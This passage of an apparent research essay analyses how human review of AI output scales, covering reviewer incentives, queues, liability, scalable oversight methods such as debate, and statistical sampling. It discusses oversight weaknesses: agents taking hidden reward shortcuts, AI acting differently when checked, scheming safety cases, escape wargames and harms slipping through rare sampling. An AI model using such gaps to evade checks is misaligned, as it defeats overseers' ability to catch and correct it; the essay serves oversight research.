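Firms may also use the saved time to employ fewer people, which Gans notes will happen if demand for the work does not grow enough. Benjamin Jones's *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) mentions that the payments company Block announced a cut from 10,000 staff to fewer than 6,000 because of AI tools. If a ten-person team shrank to six and each of them reviewed for 32 hours a week, total weekly review time would rise from 40 hours to 192, or 4.8 times as much, compared with eight times as much if all ten stayed.

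If labour moves into checking, reviewers' hours and pay should rise where output grows fastest. At the company in He and colleagues' study, output per developer doubled, but the median reviewer still wrote comments in only about three reviews a month. This counts against the optimistic argument, at least for careful review in the first year. Radiology fits the argument better, because practices hired more radiologists as scans increased.

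### Paying people to look for rare errors

Even a company with enough reviewers has to motivate them. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a problem that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox: the more reliable AI becomes, the more it costs to keep people checking it properly. Experiments found that people's attention lapsed when errors were rare, but the paradox applies even to people who never get tired or distracted, because they can usually get the right answer by approving whatever the AI produced.

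Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an employer can see whether the final answer is correct but not how hard the reviewer worked. The reviewer's effort affects the outcome only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability q, so a bonus for correct answers rewards effort only a fraction q of the time.

In a simplified version, attention costs the reviewer the equivalent of $5 per item, and an attentive reviewer catches every error. The employer pays a bonus b for each correct answer. Paying attention raises the expected bonus by q × b, so b has to be at least $5 / q:

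| AI error rate | Bonus needed per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | $50 |
| 1% | $500 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 |

The employer pays this bonus on nearly every item, since the AI is usually right anyway. Yin and colleagues consider spot checks, comparisons between reviewers and bonuses for overall accuracy, and show that these more complicated schemes don't remove the problem. As long as pay depends only on whether answers are correct, the required payment grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, although it might grow more slowly than in the table.

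Their result assumes that pay can't be negative. An employer that could fine a reviewer $5,000 for each missed error would not need to pay such large bonuses. But few people would accept a job on those terms, and dismissal is a limited punishment for someone who can easily find another job.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the employer plants an error in 5% of items and pays reviewers $100 for each one they find, careful checking earns a reviewer an average of $5 per item from the employer, however reliable the AI is. Reviewers must not be able to tell the planted errors from real ones, and the employer has to remove any they miss.

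Bastani and Cachon expect that without such a scheme, some firms will delay using better AI, some will rely on AI without human checking, and some will choose less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) found in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a firm that wants effort from its staff may invest less in AI reliability.

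Directing people to the uncertain cases is another way to make attention worthwhile. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in experiments that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the confident cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. Review time would then grow with the number of uncertain cases, so the elasticity could still be 1 if their share of the output stayed the same.

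The incentive models predict how attentive people are more than how many hours they record. If AI improves while output grows, firms that pay for accuracy will buy less attention per item, so attentive review time will grow more slowly than output (an elasticity below 1). It could even shrink (a negative elasticity) if firms give up on human review. But a firm that pays by the hour might see recorded review time grow in step with output while reviewers became less attentive. An employer could test the theory by planting errors at a constant rate, without offering bonuses, and measuring what share reviewers found as the AI improved. If reviewers kept finding the same share at the same pay, the theory would not describe them well.

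Firms might also decide that attention is worth paying more for. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) model finance workers who can slack off more safely when AI is better. In the model, employers have to pay these workers more as a result, but AI can still increase demand for them.

### When changes arrive faster than people can check them

The models so far have no queue, although work often has to wait for a reviewer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat a team as a single server with a fixed number of hours for checking and repairs. If work arrives at random, the average wait before anyone starts on an item is:

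W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) / 2 × m / C

C is the team's capacity in hours per week, m is the average human time per item, and ρ is the share of capacity in use. The term v measures how much the time per item varies. It is 0 if every item takes the same time and 1 if the standard deviation equals the average.

Suppose the ten-person team from earlier examples has up to 50 hours a week for review, needs 24 minutes for each pull request, and has a v of 1:

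| Pull requests per week | Review hours | Capacity in use | Average wait (working hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 110 | 44 | 88% | 2.3 |
| 120 | 48 | 96% | 7.7 |
| 124 | 49.6 | 99.2% | 40 |

Output grows by 24%, but the average wait grows about 30-fold. At 125 pull requests a week, the queue has no stable length. Small increases in output can therefore have little effect for a long time and then suddenly cause serious delays.

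Missed errors make the queue worse because they have to be repaired later. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, doing a task by hand takes an hour. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain a missed error that takes more than two hours to repair. The AI route averages 51 minutes per task, but an occasional long repair delays every task behind it, so waits are longer with AI unless the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time without it.

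Reviewers can respond by checking less. Bartolucci and Vivo use the same curve for finding errors as Lijo did, but include the cost of making other items wait. The best time to spend on an item is then:

t\* = κ × ln(qL / (κθ))

As before, κ is the average time needed to find an error and q is the chance that an item contains one. L is the loss if the error is missed, and θ is the cost of an hour of review, including the delay to everything else in the queue. An item is worth checking only if q is above κθ / L. A longer queue raises θ, so reviewers spend less time on each item and leave more items unchecked.

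In one numerical example, risky drafts become more common while the number of drafts stays the same. Reviewers have more to check and the queue grows, which makes their time more valuable. The lowest risk that justifies a check rises from 11% to 33%. For a draft with an 80% chance of error, the best checking time falls from about an hour to 27 minutes. Reviewers who make the best use of their time therefore check each risky draft less carefully when risky drafts are most common.

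In the model, if the way of reviewing stays fixed, checking time grows in proportion to output (an elasticity of 1) until the team reaches capacity, then stops growing (an elasticity of 0). If reviewers become more selective as the queue grows, the elasticity falls below 1 before they reach capacity. The company in He and colleagues' study followed a similar path. Waits grew longer at first, then fell as fewer changes went through careful review.

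However, under the model, reviewers should also skip the safest changes. If records showed that teams skipped risky and safe changes equally often when busy, or that people reviewed changes of similar risk more thoroughly in busy weeks, that would count against the model. Bartolucci and Vivo also hold capacity fixed, so their model doesn't cover firms that respond to a queue by hiring, as radiology practices did, or authors who submit less when the wait gets too long.

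### Making firms pay for mistakes

Liability changes how much a firm gains from checking. In the earlier example, a $40 check prevented $80 of damage, but the firm skipped it because it bore only a quarter of the damage. If the law made the firm pay for all the damage, each check would save it $80, so it would check every item. Review time would then grow in proportion to output, as long as the firm could find reviewers at that price.

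Whether people check AI output also depends on who is liable for mistakes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who uses AI advice and can pay to verify it. If the expert is liable for harm to others, they have the right incentive to check. If the AI's developer is liable, the expert can pass on the cost of a mistake and has less reason to check. But the developer then has a reason to invest in accuracy that it otherwise lacks because users can't see how much it invests.

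De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only when human checking is essential. Once the technology is accurate enough, society can do without checking, and making the developer liable improves the AI further. Between these two cases, improving the AI can do harm by leading experts to stop checking while it is still worthwhile.

Experts who care about their reputation may check AI output even when they are not liable. They may also avoid AI when the developer is liable, because they know they will be tempted not to check and could still be blamed for a bad result.

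Some current rules and contracts put the cost of harm on developers. The EU has extended strict product liability to software and AI systems, so an injured person does not have to prove that the producer was negligent. It withdrew a separate proposal that would, in many cases, have presumed that AI operators were at fault. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, putting the cost on developers encourages them to improve their systems but gives users less reason to check the output.

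Catalini and colleagues expect a market in which companies sell AI work with a guarantee to pay if it fails. Catalini calls this "liability as a service", Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*. Such a company has a reason to check the work, but only enough to keep its expected losses low. It might review a sample and set aside money to cover failures in the rest.

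Liability also gives firms a reason to pay for checking, but it doesn't increase the number of people who can do it. If many firms become liable at once and compete for the same experts, the price of a check might rise from $40 to $100. A firm for which each check prevents $80 of damage would then rather pay for the damage. Better AI can also reduce checking. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.4%, a $40 check prevents only $32 of damage, so even a fully liable firm should skip it.

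Liability should raise the amount of checking, but it keeps the elasticity near 1 only if error rates and the price of checking stay about the same. Researchers could test whether liability raises checking by comparing review hours for similar work before and after a change in who pays for mistakes. If firms bought insurance or added disclaimers and their review hours did not change, liability would not have the effect these models predict.

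## What scalable oversight methods assume about human time

Liability and better pay can lead firms to buy more hours of checking. Scalable oversight methods are meant to get more supervision out of each hour. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for two different problems, and a method that solves one may do little for the other.

### Too much to check, or too hard to check

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats scalable oversight as the problem of ensuring safe behaviour when people only occasionally have time to check what they really care about. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but people don't have time to do that for every training attempt. The designers have to rely mostly on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may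 learn to hide the mess under the rug.

Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. This definition is about difficulty. In one of their examples, people without medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor. They could not tell whether the advice was right by spending longer reading it.

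Their experiment shows that the two problems are closely related. In one task, participants answered questions about a 5,000-word story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on a language model to find the relevant parts. On this task and a set of specialised exam questions, people with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The results cover only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who did far better unaided than the others. The participants were capable of understanding the stories, but the time limit made the task hard, just as having 50 more pull requests waiting makes it hard to review one.

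Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the number of actions AI systems will take is a more central problem than the difficulty of understanding any one of them. People could understand any single action if they investigated for long enough, but there will be too many actions to do this for all of them. A project therefore has to decide how much human labour to spend on each action, and that decision determines how subtle a problem it can detect.

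### Three numbers

Human effort in these methods depends on how many judgements people make, how long each one takes, and how reliable it is. Total review time is the number of judgements multiplied by the time per judgement. Ten hours is enough for 9,000 judgements of four seconds each, or 25 of 24 minutes each. Shlegeris suggests that larger models may learn more from each judgement. If so, developers may do better to collect fewer judgements and spend longer on each.

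Reliability depends on the kind of mistakes as well as their number, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many judgements and shared ones do not.

### Reward models

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a second neural network, now usually called a reward model, to predict what people would say. The process had three parts, which ran at the same time:

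- The system practised a task, such as an Atari game or making a simulated robot walk.
- People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one.
- The reward model learned to predict their choices, and the system trained on its scores.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to two clips, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability:

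P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If one clip scores a point higher than another, people should therefore prefer it about 73% of the time. The researchers also assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time.

For each task, contractors made several hundred to several thousand comparisons, at three to five seconds each. The comparisons took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time and covered less than 1% of what the system did. Once the reward model works, it can score another million attempts without any more human time.

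This saving lasts only while the reward model's predictions remain good. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the system from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. Allowing for random answers also doesn't help when people consistently prefer something that only looks good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that a reward model learns what people approve of, and that an AI system can exploit any difference between that and what is good. It adds that people make simple mistakes because they lack time, attention or care. Four seconds may be enough to judge a robot's backflip, but nobody can judge a 600-line pull request that quickly.

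### Amplification

Some questions are too big for one person to answer, or even to check an answer to. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes that a person break such a question into smaller ones, have copies of an AI system answer them, and combine the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer in one step, which makes its copies more useful for harder questions. Someone looking for the biggest risks in a hundred-page design document could ask about its parts without reading it all.

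This replaces a few hard judgements with many easy ones. To limit how many the person has to make, another model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, then produces the training data in their place. In the experiments, learning to imitate this process took tens of thousands of examples, compared with tens of millions for learning to solve the tasks directly. At one minute each, 20,000 examples would take a person about 333 hours, and 20 million would take about 333,000 hours.

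However, no people took part in the experiments. A hand-written algorithm split up the tasks, which were puzzles such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The experiments therefore can't show how long people would take or whether they could split up real questions well. Small mistakes may also add up. If a person handled each of 100 pieces correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake spoiled the answer, the final answer would be right only about 37% of the time.

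### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge has to follow this one line of argument but not compare everything about both places.

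A similar method shortens the checking of long calculations. When Alice reports the result of a million-step simulation, she also gives its state at the halfway point. Bob says which half contains an error, Alice gives the state in the middle of that half, and they continue. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. A simulation twice as long needs only one more round.

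Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate can answer any question in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, even if the solution takes an astronomical number of steps. The judge's computing time has to meet the same limit as the memory.

Debate requires one human judgement per question, which takes as long as following one line of argument. That judgement can be reliable only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and regard it as something to test. They also thought people might not have time to judge every debate, in which case a reward model trained on human verdicts could judge most of them.

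### How few judgements are enough in theory

The PSPACE result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that debate can work when the honest debater has limited computing power. One debater carries out a procedure and writes down every step. The other points to a step that looks wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters can also question copies of each other that have not seen the rest of the debate, which the paper calls cross-examination.

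Their theorem for a consistent judge, who always gives the same answer to the same question, is as follows. Suppose a procedure decides a yes-or-no question in T steps, and each question it puts to human judgement has length l. Then there is a debate with cross-examination in which:

- each honest debater needs O(T log T) computing time;
- the judging side needs O(l log T) computing time;
- it consults human judgement O(1) times, a fixed number that does not depend on T;
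- the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

(O(T log T) means at most some constant times T log T.) If the procedure becomes a thousand times longer, people still make the same number of judgements.

Real people are less consistent, so a second theorem lets the answers vary at random. It covers procedures whose results are not too sensitive to those answers. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if replacing the judge with another whose chance of saying yes to any question differs by at most δ changes the chance of a final yes by less than K × δ. Any such procedure has a debate that consults human judgement O(K²) times. The debate accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating it makes the result more reliable. The honest debaters need O(K² T log T) computing time, and the judging side needs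 O(K² + l log T). The debate saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

A fixed number of human judgements can still be very large. When K is 1, the published protocol uses about 20 million of them to check whether the share of people who would say yes is within 1/600 of what A claimed. At five seconds each, they would take nearly 28,000 hours. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a tighter analysis could probably reduce the number, but the theorem describes how effort grows and shouldn't be used to estimate how many people are needed.

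Both theorems also assume that a person with enough time could check the whole procedure, and that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. The theorems do not cover a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort more finely, by counting the bits the judge must read. For a calculation of G simple logical operations, log₂ G + 3 bits are enough, because B's message gives the location of the disputed operation and the judge then reads three values. That is 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion. But the debaters are again all-powerful and the judge makes no mistakes. The bit count also doesn't measure time, since a person may need half an hour to understand one disputed step.

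### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can sometimes win by making the flaw in an argument too hard to find. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to find that the number is not prime, but neither can work out which range contains a factor, so her opponent, Bob, can't show the judge which of her claims is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also come up in experiments.

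The 2023 protocol avoids obfuscation by making the debater write out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead has one debater, Alice, split her claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim for which she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and splits it again. A person judges only in the last round. If Alice has hidden one false subclaim among 100, Bob can give each a 1% chance of being false, and she can't show that any of his estimates is far off.

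The paper's example is a large pull request. The reviewing AI claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the coding AI defends it by citing the documentation of a software library. The reviewing AI answers that the company uses a different version of the library. A person can check the version quickly without reading the pull request.

The theorem applies to questions for which both a correct yes and a correct no have proofs that can be checked, with human help, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. It has two further conditions:

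- Some strategy available to Alice correctly answers the question and every subclaim.
- The argument is stable. If each subclaim's answer has a chance of at most δ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × δ, where ρ is a constant.

Let d be the number of levels at which Alice splits claims, and ε a chosen error rate. Suppose each condition holds with probability at least 1 − ε/ρ^(d+1) over the questions. Alice then answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, provided that training has come closer than ε/ρ^(d+1) to an equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as his computing power allows. He needs only moderately more of it than she does if each claim splits into a few subclaims. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. This is the version corrected in July 2026.)

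These conditions can be very demanding. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. If ρ is 4 at each of ten levels and ε is 1%, the conditions must hold for all but about one question in 420 million. True arguments that are too delicate will lose, which is safer than accepting false ones but makes the method less useful. The theorem limits the number of human judgements in each debate, but not the number of debates that training needs.

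### When the AI is more capable than its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones. They rated the models' abilities with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap:

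| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden culprit in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault that a model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

These estimates allow oversight to proceed in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. This could save a lot of human time, because people might need to check only the first model. But every stage has to succeed. If three stages each worked 80% of the time, independently, all three would work only 51% of the time.

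Every player in the study was a language model, so it measures difficulty, not human time. It suggests that the same amount of output could become harder to oversee, because AI systems improve faster than people do. In the code game, however, stronger models did better mainly because their hidden faults worked as intended more often, and the faults that worked were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

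### What people do with a debate

Experiments with judges have been less decisive than the theorems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI or person argues for one answer. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

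Many of these studies gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read in full. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety research, debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge the question directly when nothing is hidden from the judge. Debate may still help a reviewer who has too much output to check, because that reviewer is much like a judge who can't read the whole text.

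In the experiments with AI agents described earlier, people who caught a mistake took an average of about 4 to 11 minutes. Those experiments did not test debate, but they suggest that judging a useful piece of AI work takes minutes, while the comparisons used for early reward models took seconds.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also allows for a person who makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a properly done check would still pass a false claim, and how often the person does the check wrong. An organisation would have to measure both rates for its own reviewers, who could make more mistakes as they became busier.

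### Flat, slow and proportional review time

The methods differ in which kinds of growth require more human time:

| Method | Needs more human time | Needs little or no more |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | New kinds of behaviour | More output of a familiar kind |
| Amplification with a trained imitator | New kinds of question to split up | More questions of a familiar kind |
| Debate with a human judge | More items | Longer items |
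| Doubly-efficient debate | More disputed items, or results that depend more precisely on human answers | Longer items |

If review time stays flat as output grows, reward models and amplification can still work as long as the AI keeps doing similar things. If review time grows slowly, people could also judge new kinds of work, as long as these appear more slowly than the output grows. If it grows in proportion to output, people would have enough time to judge everything in full, and the only remaining problem would be work that is too difficult for them to judge.

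Debate with a human judge is harder to sustain, because every item needs a verdict. Suppose the ten-person team from earlier examples goes from 100 pull requests a week to 10,000, and debate cuts the time for each from 24 minutes to four:

| Growth in review time | Hours per week | Full reviews | Debates judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40 | 100 (1%) | 600 (6%) |
| Slow (an elasticity of 0.3) | 159 | 400 (4%) | 2,400 (24%) |
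| Proportional until the team does nothing else | 400 | 1,000 (10%) | 6,000 (60%) |

Debate gives the team a one-time sixfold increase in checking productivity. If output then grows sixfold, checking takes as much time as it did before debate, unless the method also improves.

The team could instead hold one debate about the whole week's work. The coding AI would claim that none of the 10,000 changes has a serious flaw, and the reviewing AI would name the change it thought was worst. The theorem for doubly-efficient debate says this would take a fixed number of judgements if the judge were perfectly consistent. It would not save anything with a judge whose answers vary, because a tiny chance of a different answer on each change adds up over 10,000 changes, making K roughly as large as the number of changes. A claim that most of the changes are good would be much more stable, but also much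 less useful to a company that one bad change could harm.

### Training and checking finished work

A judgement made during training can influence everything the AI does later. If 1,000 comparisons take four seconds each and the trained system then gives a million answers, people have spent 0.004 seconds per answer. A judgement about a finished pull request usually decides only whether it merges. It influences later pull requests only if developers use the result to retrain the AI, or if the reviewer passes on what they learned.

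Mistakes spread in the same way. A reviewer who wrongly approves a finished change lets through one mistake, but if people wrongly prefer a certain kind of answer during training, the system may give that kind of answer a million times.

Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for training, and wrote that a trained system could give its answer without a debate. In the 2023 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate still takes place when the AI is in use, but no person judges it. People accept one debater's answer unless the other objects. Under both plans, people spend no time checking each finished item, whereas many software teams still require a person to approve every change.

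In most everyday checking, a person decides whether to accept the work of a single AI system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that this is structured like consultancy, the arrangement in which judges did worse. A developer who reads a coding agent's explanation of its own change has no opponent to point out omissions, unless the company runs a second AI as a critic.

Training also needs new judgements as systems change. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive and often offline, meaning that people provide them before training begins. Developers who reuse old labels for a new model save time but lose the protection that fresh comparisons gave the 2017 experiments. If developers train new models more often and for more kinds of work, the time people spend on training judgements will grow, though probably far more slowly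 than output.

### Whether volume becomes a problem before difficulty

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm people long before the work becomes too hard for experts. They add that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. If they are right, companies are relying on ordinary review while researchers develop methods for a problem that will arrive later.

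Outside reviewers raised a similar concern about Google DeepMind. The company had argued that its AI systems could not scheme against it successfully, partly because they would face oversight at least as strong as its employees do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out the counterargument that review capacity is unlikely to grow with the volume of AI output, and that people will look less closely as they come to trust the systems. This is a prediction, but the code review records described earlier are consistent with it.

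*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by increasing the need, or narrow it by giving people better monitoring tools. A company may also leave some of its oversight capacity unused because oversight takes money or time.

The main reply to the objection is that people don't need to check everything if training has given the AI good reasons to behave well. In a debate where honesty is the best strategy, systems that have learned to play well will be honest even when no one is judging. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when a person should oversee an AI system, and proves that minimal oversight can be safe if the interaction has the right structure.

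Penalizing an AI when it is caught cheating could reduce how much of its work people need to check. Suppose a coding agent gains one point of reward by taking a hidden shortcut and loses 100 if a reviewer catches it. If reviewers caught every shortcut in the changes they checked, they would need to check just over 1% of changes for the expected loss to exceed the gain. If they caught only 39%, the share of defects that participants fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, they would need to check about 2.6%. For 10,000 changes a week at 24 minutes each, that would take roughly 103 hours, compared with 4,000 to review everything.

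But those 103 hours would still double whenever output doubled. To keep review time flat, developers would have to double the penalty each time, or reviewers would have to get better at catching shortcuts. The penalty also works only if the reviewers' findings feed back into training, and it deters only shortcuts that the AI can recognise as shortcuts. An agent that misunderstood what a customer wanted would make the same mistake however large the penalty was.

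## What a fixed number of human hours can still establish

Checking 300 items takes the same time however many others there are, while checking 1% of all items takes twice as long when output doubles. At 24 minutes each, 300 items would take the ten-person team from earlier examples 120 hours, or three weeks of its usual review time. If the team picks the items at random, it can estimate how often its output is bad, but it is unlikely to catch any particular bad item.

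### Estimating the fault rate

If a share q of all items has a fault, the chance that n randomly chosen items contain none is:

P(no faults) = (1 − q)^n

If 1% of items are faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of 300 is about 5%. A team that finds none in 300 items can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is no higher than about 1%. For any sample of more than about 30 items with no faults found, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of items checked. Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

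The total number of items hardly affects the result. If 1% of items were bad, a random sample of 300 would include no bad ones 4.7% of the time if there were 10,000 items, and 4.9% of the time if there were a million.

The true rate could be far lower than the upper limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that a side effect can seem more common than it is when companies use 3/n to assign its frequency category.

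A sample of AI output often contains some faults. One fault in 300 items raises the upper limit on the true fault rate to about 1.6%. If the team finds 30 faults, the true rate is probably between 7% and 14%. That is precise enough for the team to notice that a new AI model makes far more mistakes than the old one, or to decide whether some kinds of change need a reviewer.

### Bad items outside the sample

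A low fault rate can still mean a lot of bad items:

| Random sample of 300 with no faults found | 10,000 items | 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the fault rate | 1% | 1% |
| Bad items this limit allows | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance that the sample includes one particular bad item | 3% | 0.03% |
| Chance that it includes at least one of 10 bad items | 26% | 0.3% |
| Chance that it includes at least one of 100 bad items | 95% | 3% |

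The last three rows use the formula for catching at least one of k bad items in a sample of n out of N:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

To show that a million items include no more than 100 bad ones, the team would need to check a sample of 30,000 and find no bad ones, which would take 12,000 hours. So the review time needed to track the fault rate can stay flat as output grows (an elasticity of 0), but the time needed to show that the number of bad items is within a fixed limit grows in proportion to output (an elasticity of 1).

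Which of these a company needs depends on how much damage a bad item can do. If each one wastes a few minutes of a customer's time, the company can weigh the average damage against the savings from AI. If a single bad change could expose every customer's data, a fault rate below 1% is not very reassuring.

Sampling works better when an AI system repeats its mistakes. Suppose a coding agent misunderstands a software library and makes the same error in 1% of a million changes. A sample of 300 changes will probably include at least one of these errors, and developers can then search for the rest.

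### Reviewers who miss faults

The figures so far assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only a share d, the chance of catching at least one bad item becomes:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − d × n/N)^k

If reviewers catch only a fraction d of the faults in the n items they check, the upper limit on the fault rate rises to 3/(d × n). Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 39% of the defects. If the team's reviewers did no better, finding no faults in a sample of 300 would put the limit at 2.6% instead of 1%. The chance of catching at least one of 100 bad items among 10,000 would fall from 95% to 69%. Lowering the limit to 1% again would take about 770 items and 308 hours.

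A team with fixed hours also has to choose between checking more items and spending longer on each. The table returns to an earlier example, in which the team has 40 hours and reviewers need ten minutes to understand a change and then another five, on average, to find a fault:

| Minutes per item | Items checked | Share of faults recognised | Upper limit on the fault rate if none are found |
|---|---|---|---|
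| 8 | 300 | 0% | None |
| 12 | 200 | 33% | 4.5% |
| 18 | 133 | 80% | 2.8% |
| 24 | 100 | 94% | 3.2% |
| 48 | 50 | Almost 100% | 6% |

Eight-minute reviews again find nothing, but the most thorough reviews aren't the best choice either, because they cover too few items.

### When a sample represents the rest

The sample has to be random. At He and colleagues' company, people still reviewed 68% of pull requests, far more than any sample discussed here. But those reviews can't show how good the other 32% were, because people may have skipped changes that looked safe or tedious. A team can check more of the risky changes, as long as it chooses at random within each category and calculates a separate rate for each.

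Reviewers also have to be able to recognise the faults. When readers see a claim that a drug had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Some faults in AI output, such as a design that becomes hard to maintain after two years, may be impossible to recognise in the week of the review, in which case checking a larger sample doesn't help.

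Finally, the output must not change with its chance of being checked. People who know that a colleague will read a change may prepare it more carefully, and an AI system that can tell when people are checking might do the same. Choosing the sample after the work is finished prevents this, unless something revealed beforehand which changes would be chosen. Choosing late doesn't stop an AI system that tries to do harm through one change in a million, since a sample of 300 has a 99.97% chance of missing that change.

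A sample is also informative only about the AI model and the kind of work it came from, so the team has to sample again when it switches to a new model. Sampling time grows with the number of models and kinds of work the team wants to know about, but not with the amount of output.

### Having AI choose what people read

Instead of choosing at random, a team can have an AI system screen everything and pass on only the suspicious items. The number people then have to read is:

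flagged items = N × (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

Here a is the share of bad items that the screener flags, and b is the share of good items that it flags by mistake. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite research in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written program specifications, so 75% is a plausible value for a. If the fault rate is 1% and the screener wrongly flags 5% of good items, the results are:

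| | 10,000 items | 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items flagged | 75 | 7,500 |
| Good items flagged | 495 | 49,500 |
| Hours to read all flagged items | 228 | 22,800 |
| Hours to read everything | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Bad items missed | 25 | 2,500 |

Screening saves 94% of the reading in both cases, but the remaining 6% grows with output, just as the number of exceptions does in management by exception. A team with 40 hours can read 100 flagged items, which is 1% of 10,000 but 0.01% of a million.

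Even with no false alarms, the screener would flag 7,500 bad items in a million, and people would need 3,000 hours to read them. The flagged share can fall far enough to fit a fixed number of hours only if the AI system makes fewer mistakes or the screener misses more of them. The team could also have AI repair the flagged items and have people read only a sample of the results. That would keep human time flat, but people would no longer see most of the known problems.

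Someone also has to find out how much the screener misses. In the example, about 0.27% of unflagged items are bad, so a random sample of 300 would contain no faults 45% of the time. Planting known faults and counting how many the screener flags takes less human time, because nobody has to read any unflagged items. With 100 planted faults, a measured miss rate of 25% would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. The result would apply only to faults like the planted ones, though, and the screener may be worst at the kinds nobody thought to plant.

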